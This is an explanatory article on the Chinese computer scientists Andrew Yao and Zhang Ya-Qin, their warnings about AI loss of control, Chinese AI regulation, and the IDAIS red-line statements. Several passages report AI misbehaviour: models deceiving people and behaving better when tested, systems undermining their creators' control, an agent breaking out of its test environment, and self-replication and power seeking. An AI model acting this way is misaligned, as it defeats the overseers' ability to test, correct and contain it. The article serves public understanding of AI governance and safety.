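# Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin on AI safety in China

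## Who Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are, and the debate they entered

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (姚期智) and Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) are computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and two of the most senior people in China to have warned publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They warn about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and above all about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In October 2023 they joined the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in starting the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

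Many researchers around the world have voiced similar fears, but Yao and Zhang stand out because powerful people in China listen to them. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, considers Yao perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China (*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, 2024). The Economist counted both men in a small group of elite scientists who have influence with the Communist Party and are pushing back against officials who want faster AI development (*Is Xi an AI doomer?*, 2024).

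### Two careers

Yao won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2000, while he was a professor at Princeton. He won it for his work on the theory of computation, the study of what computers can do and what resources they need to do it. According to the Kyoto Prize's biography *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, his main contributions include communication complexity (how much information separate computers must exchange to solve a problem together) and ways for several parties to compute a joint result without showing one another their data. None of this work is in machine learning, and his authority on AI in China comes at least as much from what he did after 2004, when he left Princeton for Tsinghua.

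In 2005 Yao founded the Yao Class, a very selective undergraduate programme in computer science. Its graduates started Megvii, an AI software company, and Pony.ai, which develops self-driving cars. The South China Morning Post put the combined peak value of his protégés' start-ups at more than US$12 billion (*China's AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad*). Other graduates took posts at Stanford and Princeton, according to TIME (2024), which also credited Yao with setting up four AI institutes in China since 2018. In April 2024 Tsinghua made him head of its new College of AI, which is meant to produce breakthroughs in the foundations of AI and train elite researchers. Tsinghua includes "AI safety theory" in the college's research plans, alongside large models, autonomous systems and robotics.

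Two months after that appointment, Xi Jinping replied to a letter in which Yao had described his twenty years of work at Tsinghua. Analysts often cite the reply as proof of Yao's political standing, and it is good evidence of that. In the full Chinese text, *习近平给中国科学院院士、清华大学教授姚期智的回信* (2024), Xi praised Yao's teaching and research and asked him to help China become self-reliant in science and technology. Yao responded in similar terms, telling Zhao (2024), in *President's reply seen as great honor for academic*, that contributing to China's rejuvenation was the greatest honour of his life. The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in Xi's reply, which makes it poor evidence of his views on AI risk, though the newsletter ChinaTalk lists it among signs that he favours scientists who worry about AI.

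Zhang came to Tsinghua from industry. He spent 16 years at Microsoft, where he ran its Asian research laboratory and chaired Microsoft China, and was then president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, from 2014 to 2019. He ran self-driving cars and cloud computing there, among other businesses, and also government relations, according to the Committee of 100's profile *Ya-Qin Zhang*. In 2020 he became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

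Both men have had commercial interests in AI. An undated profile, The Org's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, lists Yao as Chief Advisor to Pony.ai. Tsinghua University's profile *Ya-Qin Zhang* says that Zhang sits on the boards of four public companies and chairs the alliance of more than 200 partners around Apollo, Baidu's open platform for self-driving cars. They may no longer hold some of these posts. These ties make their warnings somewhat more credible, because people with a stake in an industry gain little by telling governments that it might end in disaster. The ties are a better reason to be suspicious of the remedies they propose, since they might prefer more research money to rules that keep products off the market. However, a limit on the largest models would probably cost Pony.ai little, because self-driving cars are a different business from frontier models.

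### How a professor reaches the leadership

In Washington, technology executives dominate arguments about AI policy. In Beijing, according to Sheehan, company heads are less eager to debate in public and less able to shape the debate, and officials turn to academics, who fill the government's advisory bodies and comment on policy. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe professors as a main channel for policy ideas in China, and Tsinghua as the country's top university for science and engineering. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, is one example. He chaired the expert committee that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology on AI governance, and he leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which sends recommendations to the government. Zhang is one of the institute's academic members.

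The channel also constrains the people who use it. University presidents in China are generally Party officials, and they keep research priorities in line with national goals. A Tsinghua dean who keeps warning about AI for years, including at state-backed conferences, presumably has at least the Party's tolerance.

The Politburo's "collective study sessions", at the top of the system, are meetings of about two hours at which an expert usually lectures the country's most senior leaders. Xue has given three of these lectures, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. Only two sessions have dealt with AI itself, with lectures by Gao Wen of Peking University in 2018 and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University in April 2025. Yao is not publicly known to have given one. Sheehan told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that he had never seen Yao's name attached to a session.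 But he ranked Yao among the computer scientists the government listens to most, and said he would not be surprised if Yao briefed people at that level.

Observers disagree about how much a lecture proves. In DigiChina's forum *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Asia Society, treats the sessions as important chances for experts to inform the leaders. ChinaTalk is more sceptical. It says Party staff pick a lecturer who will deliver what Xi expects, and may hold as many as three dress rehearsals to make sure. If that is right, an invitation is better evidence that Xi already agrees with a scientist than that the scientist persuaded him. The same difficulty applies to any claim that Yao changed the leadership's mind.

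Still, his warning carries more weight than one from a foreign campaigner or from a junior researcher with no seat on an advisory body and no former students running companies. China's leaders worry a good deal about falling further behind the United States, so a call for caution from abroad can easily look to them like a request to stay behind. It is hard to suspect Yao of that, because he gave up a chair at Princeton to teach in Beijing and in 2019 was urging China to "take a step ahead of others" in AI. Senior Chinese scientists' warnings are also not mainly a performance for foreigners. Most of those that Logogram collected in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* appeared on Chinese platforms, and many were speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted in English.

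There is less evidence of direct access to China's leadership for Zhang than for Yao. Zhang's influence comes more from having run a large part of the industry he is warning about.

### What Beijing regulated before autumn 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party's internet regulator, wrote the country's first AI rules, and it wrote them as an internet regulator would. Where the European Union drafted one broad law for nearly all AI systems, the CAC issued narrow regulations, each for a problem it had already noticed:

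- Rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts and videos a user sees, took effect in March 2022. Officials thought these algorithms were weakening their hold on the news agenda.
- Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes, took effect in January 2023. Providers had to label synthetic content conspicuously.
- Interim measures on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, took effect in August 2023. The CAC had published its deepfake rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had to start drafting again almost at once.

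These regulations required providers to carry out "safety/security evaluations", mostly to stop politically sensitive content from spreading. The CAC compromised somewhat on even that aim in 2023, after officials concerned with growth and American competition objected to the first draft of the generative AI measures. The final version, issued in July, gave equal weight to development and safety.

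None of this addresses loss of control. The Ministry of Science and Technology raised the subject in September 2021, when Xue's committee published "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence", a list of six norms that included a demand that AI remain under human control at all times. The norms were not legally binding and came from a single ministry, and Sheehan cautions against reading them as the view of the Party leadership. He told Colville that no other part of the government had raised loss of control before ChatGPT.

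### One word for safety and security

Much of the confusion about what Chinese officials want from AI comes from the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". In October 2023 a Chinese standards committee issued a draft titled, in English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The same translation uses "security" for *anquan* in the committee's name, the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee.

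In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee resolved to establish a system for supervising and regulating "AI *anquan*", a word that can mean security or safety. It did so at its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years. If the word means security here, the Party was promising stricter control of what chatbots tell people and stronger protection of AI systems from hackers. If it means safety, regulators would check powerful models for dangerous behaviour, much as they check medicines before sale. Sheehan prefers the safety reading because the sentence follows food and drug safety and biosafety in a passage that also covers disaster prevention, while AI-generated content comes up in a different part of the document. His argument is reasonable, but it does not establish which dangers the drafters had in mind. The official explainer mentioned jobs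 and privacy but not catastrophic risks.

The older sense is also still in use. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville warns Western readers against assuming that everyone now means the same thing by *anquan*. He points to standards the CAC released in March 2025, which require developers to guard against 31 kinds of risk, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list, and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Colville and Sheehan can both be right, since different parts of the Chinese state use the word in different senses. When a Chinese scientist asks for more spending on *anquan*, readers can therefore tell only from context what the money would buy.

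### The scientists who already feared catastrophe

For years, some Chinese researchers had used "safety" to mean preventing catastrophe. Singer and colleagues trace this concern among technical experts back to at least the late 2010s. In 2021 Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo in 2018, co-authored a paper on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across all mental work. Gao and his co-authors considered a system that repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses humans, and concluded that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The idea was familiar abroad, but it was new in China for someone with Gao's political access to express it. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also raised the concern early, and Yao had been touching on it in talks since about 2020.

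These views remained marginal until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, devoted a full day of its annual conference to the safety of frontier AI, with leading Chinese and Western scientists on stage. Sheehan dates the change in the Chinese debate to those months, and names Yao and Zhang, the former president of Baidu, among the senior figures who spoke out. That November Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study or test the risks of advanced AI. The British institute, which had a budget of £50 million a year, set out to test such things as whether a language model makes it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. China had no counterpart until February 2025, when a network called CnAISDA opened with Yao among its leaders, as MIRI notes in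 *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

The scientists had powerful opponents. According to The Economist, some economic policymakers warned that too much zeal for safety would damage China's competitiveness, and in 2024 the minister of science and technology, Yin Hejun, used an old Party slogan to argue that development was the country's greatest source of security. Sheehan often hears policy advisers quote a version of the slogan, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The Chinese word it uses for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so an official can agree that AI needs more *anquan* and still ask laboratories to speed up.

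## What each argued in speeches and interviews

### Yao on a new and more powerful species

Yao set out the danger he had in mind in July 2024 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), which meets in Shanghai every July with central government backing. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are creating something like a new species, far more powerful than themselves.
2. Nothing assures that the two can coexist.
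3. So if people do nothing, the result will be their elimination, either by the machine itself or by malicious people who use it.

Yao's conclusion is stronger than his premises allow. If coexistence is merely uncertain, doing nothing might end in elimination, but it might not. Yao does not really need the stronger claim, since even a modest chance of extinction would justify considerable caution.

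The two ways AI could eliminate humans also rest on different assumptions. Malicious use requires only that some people want to do great harm and that a powerful model helps them more than it helps those defending against them. For AI itself to turn on people, it would need a reason to. Calling AI a "species" implies a reason but does not establish one. Animals compete because evolution made them want to survive, and AI systems have no such history. In US Senate testimony from 2023, Bengio, Yao's partner at IDAIS, made an argument that does not depend on this analogy. He argued that an AI whose goal implies keeping itself running in effect has a goal of survival. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) includes his testimony alongside Chinese statements.

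At the same conference, Yao described a more immediate problem. He said AI has made data security 100 times harder to manage (Sun, 2024, *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*). The number looks rhetorical, but he was worried, as a cryptographer would be, that machines now have the computing power to solve many problems that used to be out of reach. He found that frightening. Most encryption protects data only as long as attackers lack the computing power or the method to break it. He wanted governments, lawyers and economists to work on the problem alongside scientists.

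By June 2025 he was talking about what the models themselves might do. MIRI quotes him as saying, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." He also called for attention to "existential risks".

### The missing guarantee

In an interview at WAIC 2025 a month later, Yao said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was arriving faster than expected (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He also drew more directly on his own field, arguing that AGI's safety was all the more important because AGI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design.

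A theoretical guarantee is a proof that a program always does what its designer specified. For example, someone who writes a program to sort lists can prove that the output will always contain the same items in the right order, even for lists nobody has tested.

Yao's best-known example of a guarantee is harder to believe at first. In 1982 he posed the millionaires' problem: two people want to know which of them is richer, but neither will reveal a fortune to the other or to a third party. Suppose Alice has 5 million and Bob has 7 million, and both know that each fortune is a whole number of millions from 1 to 10. Alice has published a key that lets anyone encrypt a number for her, and only she can decrypt the result. Yao's solution then works like this:

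1. Bob picks a large random number and encrypts it with Alice's key. He subtracts 6 from the encrypted number (one less than his fortune in millions) and sends her the result.
2. Alice decrypts ten consecutive numbers, starting with the one she received. The seventh gives Bob's random number and the other nine give gibberish, but she cannot tell which is which.
3. She divides all ten results by a random prime number and keeps the remainders. Because she has 5 million, she leaves the first five remainders alone and adds one to each of the rest. She sends Bob the list and the prime.
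4. Bob looks only at the seventh entry. He can work out what remainder his own random number should leave, and this entry is one too high, so Alice must have less than 7 million. He tells her so.

The security proof shows that neither party learns more than the answer implies. Cryptographers later made this precise by saying that Bob could have generated everything he sees during the exchange from his own fortune and the final answer alone.

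The proof rests on explicit assumptions, so a user of the protocol knows exactly what would have to go wrong. The encryption must be too hard to break, which cryptographers believe about the systems they use but have not proved. Both people must also follow the steps, because Bob could lie about his fortune at the start or lie at the end. The proof doesn't cover a thief who reads the figure off Alice's screen.

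陳榮祥 (2026) says in *知彼知己* that this line of work provides mathematical support for privacy and "trustworthy AI". This is right about privacy, since several hospitals could use such methods to train a model together without showing one another their patients' records. But they could not tell from the proof whether the model was safe.

Privacy suits mathematical proof because a leak can be defined without referring to the outside world, but a definition of harm from a large model would have to include who reads the output, what that person already knows and what they do next. A paragraph on how a virus spreads, for example, is useful to a nurse and might be useful to a terrorist. Mathematicians also have no design to start from, because nobody wrote the model's rules. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right. Researchers can prove narrow properties of some neural networks,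 for instance that slightly altering an image will not change a classifier's answer, but proving that a chatbot will never help with a weapon is much harder.

Medicines also lack theoretical guarantees, and regulators approve them on the strength of trials, so the lack of a guarantee does not by itself make AI unusually dangerous. It matters most if testing cannot take the place of proof, and Yao's remark about deception suggests that it might not. Unlike a drug, a model that can deceive its testers might behave better because it is being tested, and a good result would then be weak evidence. Yao made the two points a month apart and is not on record as connecting them, but together they make a better case than the species argument does.

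At Concordia AI's forum during WAIC 2024, the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song argued for AI systems that are safe by design, with provable guarantees. She and the other panellists agreed that existing techniques could not ensure that models were safe, according to Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing organisation. China's best-known project labelled safe by design, the SafeWork-R1 model from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, is less ambitious. Logogram found no obvious fundamental difference between how it was trained and how developers ordinarily train frontier models.

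The usual objection is that proofs may not scale. A proof about a system acting in the world needs a mathematical description of that world, and its guarantee is only as good as that description. An adequate description is feasible for a lift controller and perhaps for a warehouse robot, but nobody can describe society well enough to prove things about a general-purpose assistant. AI that is better at mathematics would solve only part of this problem. Several frontier laboratories now use theorem proving as a major test of their models, as 程程 (2026) noted in *专访张宏江*, so finding a proof may soon be the easy part, but somebody would still have to decide what it should prove.

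### Yao in 2026

In October 2025 Yao signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of superintelligent systems, Digitimes reported. Nine months later, at WAIC 2026, he sounded more excited than alarmed. He said that AI in five years will be completely different from today's, and that applying it to almost any field may produce surprising results. China Newsweek (2026), in *知名院士，发出警醒*, presented his remarks as a warning, but he was warning about being left behind. He argued that AI will keep raising the standard that research has to meet, and that even MIT and Tsinghua will stay at the front only if their people adapt quickly. For Yao the key question was how humans and AI tools can form better teams.

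Reports differ on whether Yao predicted an "AI scientist". 愛傳媒's *圖靈獎得主上海論AI未來 姚期智：機器正成「科學家」人類須重新定位角色* (2026) says he predicted one that proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and draws conclusions, but China Newsweek attributes the phrase to a report by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The phrase is probably not his, because China Newsweek had a reporter at the event, while 愛傳媒 compiled its article from mainland media. In neither account does he discuss loss of control, although a machine that can do science could presumably do AI research too.

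### Zhang on risk outside the computer

In 2023 Zhang compared AI to nuclear technology, in a remark that Wasil and Durgin translate: if humankind had a choice, perhaps it would be best never to discover uranium and radium. He has mostly been calmer since, and more interested in what to do. At the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2024, he said that the risk from AI models was still manageable but would grow rapidly as AI spread from information to physical and then biological systems. Yicai Global reported three layers:

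- While models live in software, the trouble is errors and false information.
- Once developers put them into robots and drones, or link them to the human brain, mistakes have physical effects.
- The last layer arrives when economic, financial and military systems depend on AI.

Zhang gave a slightly different list of risks in a Chinese text that his institute, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, published later that year. The first is fake audio and video, such as imitations of Joe Biden and Donald Trump during an election. The second is that a model connected to physical or biological systems escapes control or falls into the wrong hands. The third is "existential risk", which he thought might be comparable to nuclear weapons or pandemics.

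In an essay of 6 June 2024, *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"), Zhang predicted that AI would match people at handling language, images, sound and video within five years, in the physical world within ten and in biological systems within twenty. He put AGI 15 to 20 years away. That schedule would give governments years to prepare before the worst dangers appeared. A year later, Yao said AGI was coming faster than expected, which would leave them less time.

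Zhang Ya-Qin's idea is sensible, because a car crash can't be undone the way a false sentence can be corrected. But he probably underestimates the danger at the first stage, because software can do serious damage without a body. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told 程程 that he feared AI had already crossed some red lines. Zhang Ya-Qin also seems to have become more concerned about software. In April 2026 he and Yao attended the IDAIS meeting in London on AI-driven attacks, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

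### Five measures

At the Concordia AI forum on 5 July 2024, Zhang proposed five measures. He had set out the same five in more detail in the June essay:

1. **Tiered governance.** Regulators would sort models by risk, restrict where people may use the most powerful ones and evaluate them. Zhang named medicine and self-driving as areas that need strict safety standards. Elsewhere he wrote that ordinary models need little supervision, but that a model like Sora, OpenAI's video generator, must have it.
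2. **Identification.** Providers would label AI-generated content as they label advertisements. Every robot or software agent would also map to a person or company, so that when it does damage there is somebody to hold responsible.
3. **Spending on risk.** Companies, foundations and research institutes would put 10% or more of what they invest in large models into research on AI risk.
4. **Red lines.** These include a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval.
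5. **International channels.** Countries would run joint laboratories, agree on technical standards and coordinate on data privacy and security.

A cautious industry executive might accept most of this. The second measure is the most practical, because it would let courts apply ordinary liability law to machines without deciding whether a machine can be at fault. It would not help much after a real loss of control, when there might be no functioning courts. The first measure would put strict rules on self-driving, the business Zhang used to run at Baidu, which suggests he isn't proposing rules only for other people.

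He went further in the other 2024 text, calling for compulsory registration of systems above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and a fast way to shut down any system that crosses a red line, in wording close to that of the first IDAIS statement. He also rejected the view, which he said was common among technologists, that engineers should finish the technology before the government regulates it, writing that it might be too late by then.

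### Ten per cent of what?

The 10% proposal is Zhang's most concrete idea and the one he has repeated most often. But accounts differ on what the 10% is a share of, which greatly affects the amount. Suppose a developer has raised 10 billion yuan and spends 6 billion this year, including 4 billion on large models, of which 2 billion goes to research and development.

- In late November 2023 Zhang called for 10% of *capital*, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). That would be 1 billion yuan.
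- In March 2024 Yicai Global reported 10% of developers' *funds*. If this means annual spending, it comes to 600 million.
- In June 2024 Zhang wrote of at least 10% of *investment in large models*, or 400 million.
- In July 2024 Concordia AI summarised the proposal as 10% of *AI R&D efforts*, which is 200 million.

The highest figure is five times the lowest. Zhang probably did not keep changing his mind, since both of his own Chinese texts use the word for investment (投资). The variation may come from reporters and translators, but the published versions still differ too much for a finance ministry to write a rule from them.

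Any of these would be a big increase. Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, said at WAIC 2024 that only 1% of the world's resources went into alignment or safety. Some people around Zhang supported a share larger than 10%. In November 2023 Yao had signed a call for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety, and Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported the same share at the forum where Zhang presented his five measures.

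Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who had just founded an AI company, suggested in the same month as Zhang's first proposal that at least one-fifth of researchers should work on safety. If the hypothetical developer employs 500 researchers at 2 million yuan each, Lee's rule would assign 100 of them to safety, at a cost of 200 million yuan. Lee's 20% therefore costs no more than the smallest version of Zhang's 10%, because salaries are only part of an AI budget and computing is expensive. The safety researchers would also need chips to run experiments, and would not achieve much without them.

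An auditor could verify a promise about headcount more easily than one about spending, but a company could count a part-time safety researcher as one person or as a fraction of one. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who studies how to make models' decisions understandable, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly for lack of funding.

Money is harder to trace, because the same chips and experiments often serve both purposes. Making a model follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it safer and also helps it sell. If the word *anquan* were used, a company could also count the staff who filter political content. Zhang's own phrase, "AI risk research" (AI风险研究), is narrower, but he included research on regulation as well as technical work such as interpretable models, so lawyers would count too.

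A regulator could audit this spending if it published a list of qualifying work and could inspect project records, but the audit would measure what a company spent, not whether its models became safer. Zhang Ya-Qin proposed neither a list nor a penalty. In September 2026, Zhang Hongjiang still said that funding for AI safety research was far from enough.

### An optimist's warnings

Zhang is at least as enthusiastic about AI as he is worried. He opens the June 2024 essay by calling AI the engine of a fourth industrial revolution, and turns to governance only after sections on the future of large models and driverless cars. He predicted that by 2030, one new car in ten would be able to drive itself in most conditions. In the other text, he looked 50 or 100 years ahead to a new form of life that would merge humans with machines and make people, in some sense, superhuman. Yao had used the idea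 of a new species as a reason for fear, but Zhang was closer to hopeful about it because people would be part of it.

Zhang's optimism is in tension with one of his red lines. He presents software agents that write their own code and repeatedly upgrade themselves as progress, but a few pages later he says that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The two positions are compatible if a person approves every upgrade. However, waiting for approval slows the agent down, which gives its developer a commercial reason to drop the step, and Zhang does not explain who would prevent this.

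More recently, Zhang has spoken about investment as well as danger. In a June 2026 interview, *对话张亚勤：AI不是泡沫，但AI公司有泡沫*, he argued that AI is not a bubble, although some AI companies are, and that AI need not imitate or surpass people. Two years earlier, he had written of AI that would surpass human intelligence and also be kind. The 2026 remark about surpassing people was one sentence in a conversation about robots and start-ups, so it is weak evidence that he has lowered his ambitions. He still warns about AI's risks. According to the headline of an interview published on 23 November 2026, 网易's *时报访谈丨张亚勤院士：任何时候都不能只看AI机会而忽视风险*, he said people must never look only at AI's opportunities and ignore its risks.

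## The international statements they signed

Two of the measures Zhang proposed in 2024, the red lines and the register of powerful models, were already in statements he had signed with foreign scientists. Most of the statements he and Yao have signed come from IDAIS, the meetings they started with Bengio and Russell.

### How the meetings work

The four founders convene the meetings, and a small non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, has organised all but the first. FAR.AI, which researches AI safety, ran that one at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI Staff's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum started as a project inside FAR.AI and is now independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*.

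Local partners help host the meetings. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-hosted the one in Beijing, and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, the one in Venice. The Shanghai meeting had two local partners, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting at the Royal Society.

The scientists agree on a statement before taking it to policymakers and executives. In Beijing they spent the first day discussing research agendas and possible regulation, and finished with an agreed text. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' own account and it names no official. The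 Venice meeting followed the same order, with Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, among the policymakers. After the Shanghai meeting the scientists again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

| Meeting | Main claim | Main demand | Yao signed | Zhang signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 18–20 October 2023 | AI may threaten humanity's existence within decades | Register powerful models; spend a third of AI R&D on safety | Yes | Yes |
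| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Unsafe AI could cause a catastrophe within our lifetimes | Five red lines, which governments would enforce | Yes | Yes |
| Venice, 6–8 September 2024 | AI safety is a global public good | Emergency agreements, safety cases, verification research | Yes | Probably (records differ) |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Some current systems already undermine attempts to control them | Safety checks, verifiable red lines, safe-by-design research | Yes | Yes |
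| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Small groups will soon have some state-level cyberattack capabilities | Testing and delayed release under a legal compact | Yes | Yes |

The signatures for the first four meetings come from an unofficial copy of IDAIS's website. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) also lists both men for Oxford, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that both signed the London statement.

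The organisers' records conflict on whether Zhang signed the Venice statement. The list under the statement leaves him out, but the organisers' directory of participants marks him as a signatory. The list is probably incomplete, because it also leaves out Dawn Song, whom the directory marks as having signed in Venice. *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), published by Zhang's own institute, Tsinghua AIR, reports that he attended the meeting but does not list who signed.

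### A third of research spending

The Oxford signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They wanted governments to make developers register any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and submit to independent audits. They also wanted governments to be able to shut down a system that crosses a red line, along with every copy of it. Shutting down every copy of an open-weight model is close to impossible, since strangers may have copies on their own machines.

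They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety. Zhang signed this in October 2023 and about a month later publicly asked for 10%. The gap is smaller than it looks because his 10% was of a larger total. For the hypothetical company that raised 10 billion yuan and spends 2 billion on research and development, the third requested at Oxford would be about 670 million yuan. Ten percent of the company's capital would be 1 billion, but every other version of Zhang's proposal would come to less than 670 million. He may have thought a tenth was as much as Chinese companies would accept.

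The demand for a third appeared again in Beijing, but not in the official statements from Venice or London. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* printed a version of the Venice text shortly after the meeting, in which new international research funds would grow to a third of AI research and development. The archived official text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), gives the target only as "a significant fraction". Somebody probably removed the number late. The London statement has no spending target.

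### The five red lines

The Beijing meeting produced the idea that people now associate most with IDAIS. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five prohibitions:

1. Copying and self-improvement: an AI system must not have the capacity to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts too. A company that approves and assists an AI-run research project stays within the rule, however fast the project moves.
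2. Power seeking: no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". Almost everything depends on "unduly", since an AI that trades shares successfully gains some influence.
3. Weapons: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
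5. Deception: no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines. Without this rule, tests for the other four would mean little.

The rules on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, whereas the rule on power seeking forbids conduct. Regulators can test for an ability before release, but developers will find it hard to avoid creating one. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws for engineers to fix is also good at finding flaws to exploit. By April 2026 the London signatories believed that some frontier systems could already carry out attacks that used to take specialists weeks. If those systems can do this unsupervised, developers have arguably broken the rule on cyberattacks.

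To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and large training runs. Developers would have to show, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross a line. A country would lose access to global markets if an international audit found that its rules fell short of a global standard. This would give companies that sell abroad a strong reason to comply, provided that the American and Chinese governments both accepted the auditors, but it would do less about models that anyone can download free.

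### Venice and the problem of checking

The Venice signatories worked mostly on how to tell when a developer is near a red line. They proposed an international body where national safety authorities would agree on registration, incident reports, contingency plans and "tripwires", which are warning signs chosen in advance to set off a response.

They also proposed thresholds set some way below the red lines. A model below its threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above its threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the case before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue afterwards, and a system would shut down if it operated outside the conditions its safety case covered.

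Probably nobody could write such a case for a frontier model today. The signatories wrote that the science needed to control advanced AI does not yet exist, and that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Taken literally, the Venice rule would therefore stop work on the most capable models until that science was developed. The statement does not describe the rule as a pause, and some signatories may not have read it that way.

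The third proposal was research on verification, so that one state could check another's claims about, for example, a large training run. The signatories mentioned independent audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. Yao's early work on the millionaires' problem could in principle let two governments find out whether either had exceeded an agreed limit on computing power without revealing how much each had used. But a government could enter a false figure, so the method would need inspectors or trustworthy chips to establish the true ones.

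### Shanghai and present-day deception

The first three statements dealt mostly with future systems. In July 2025 the Shanghai signatories said that some AI systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* treats this as the main change from earlier statements.

The three demands were more familiar. The signatories called on developers to evaluate advanced models before release and monitor them afterwards. They wanted governments to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards, and researchers to work on systems that are safe by design. The signatories were a broad group, including Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications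 Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that tests AI and advises on policy.

### London's one-year forecast

The London statement was about people misusing AI. The signatories forecast that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly, and asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and restricted access to the most dangerous biological models and data. The statement also gives figures for what is at stake, which probably weren't calculated and which differ by language. In the version published by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, the English text gives "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

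Reports from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in autumn 2026 support about half of the forecast, which runs until April 2027. On 3 November the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Experts had seen a surge in the discovery of flaws, but not yet a matching rise in their exploitation (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining hacking software, originally written for security testers, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

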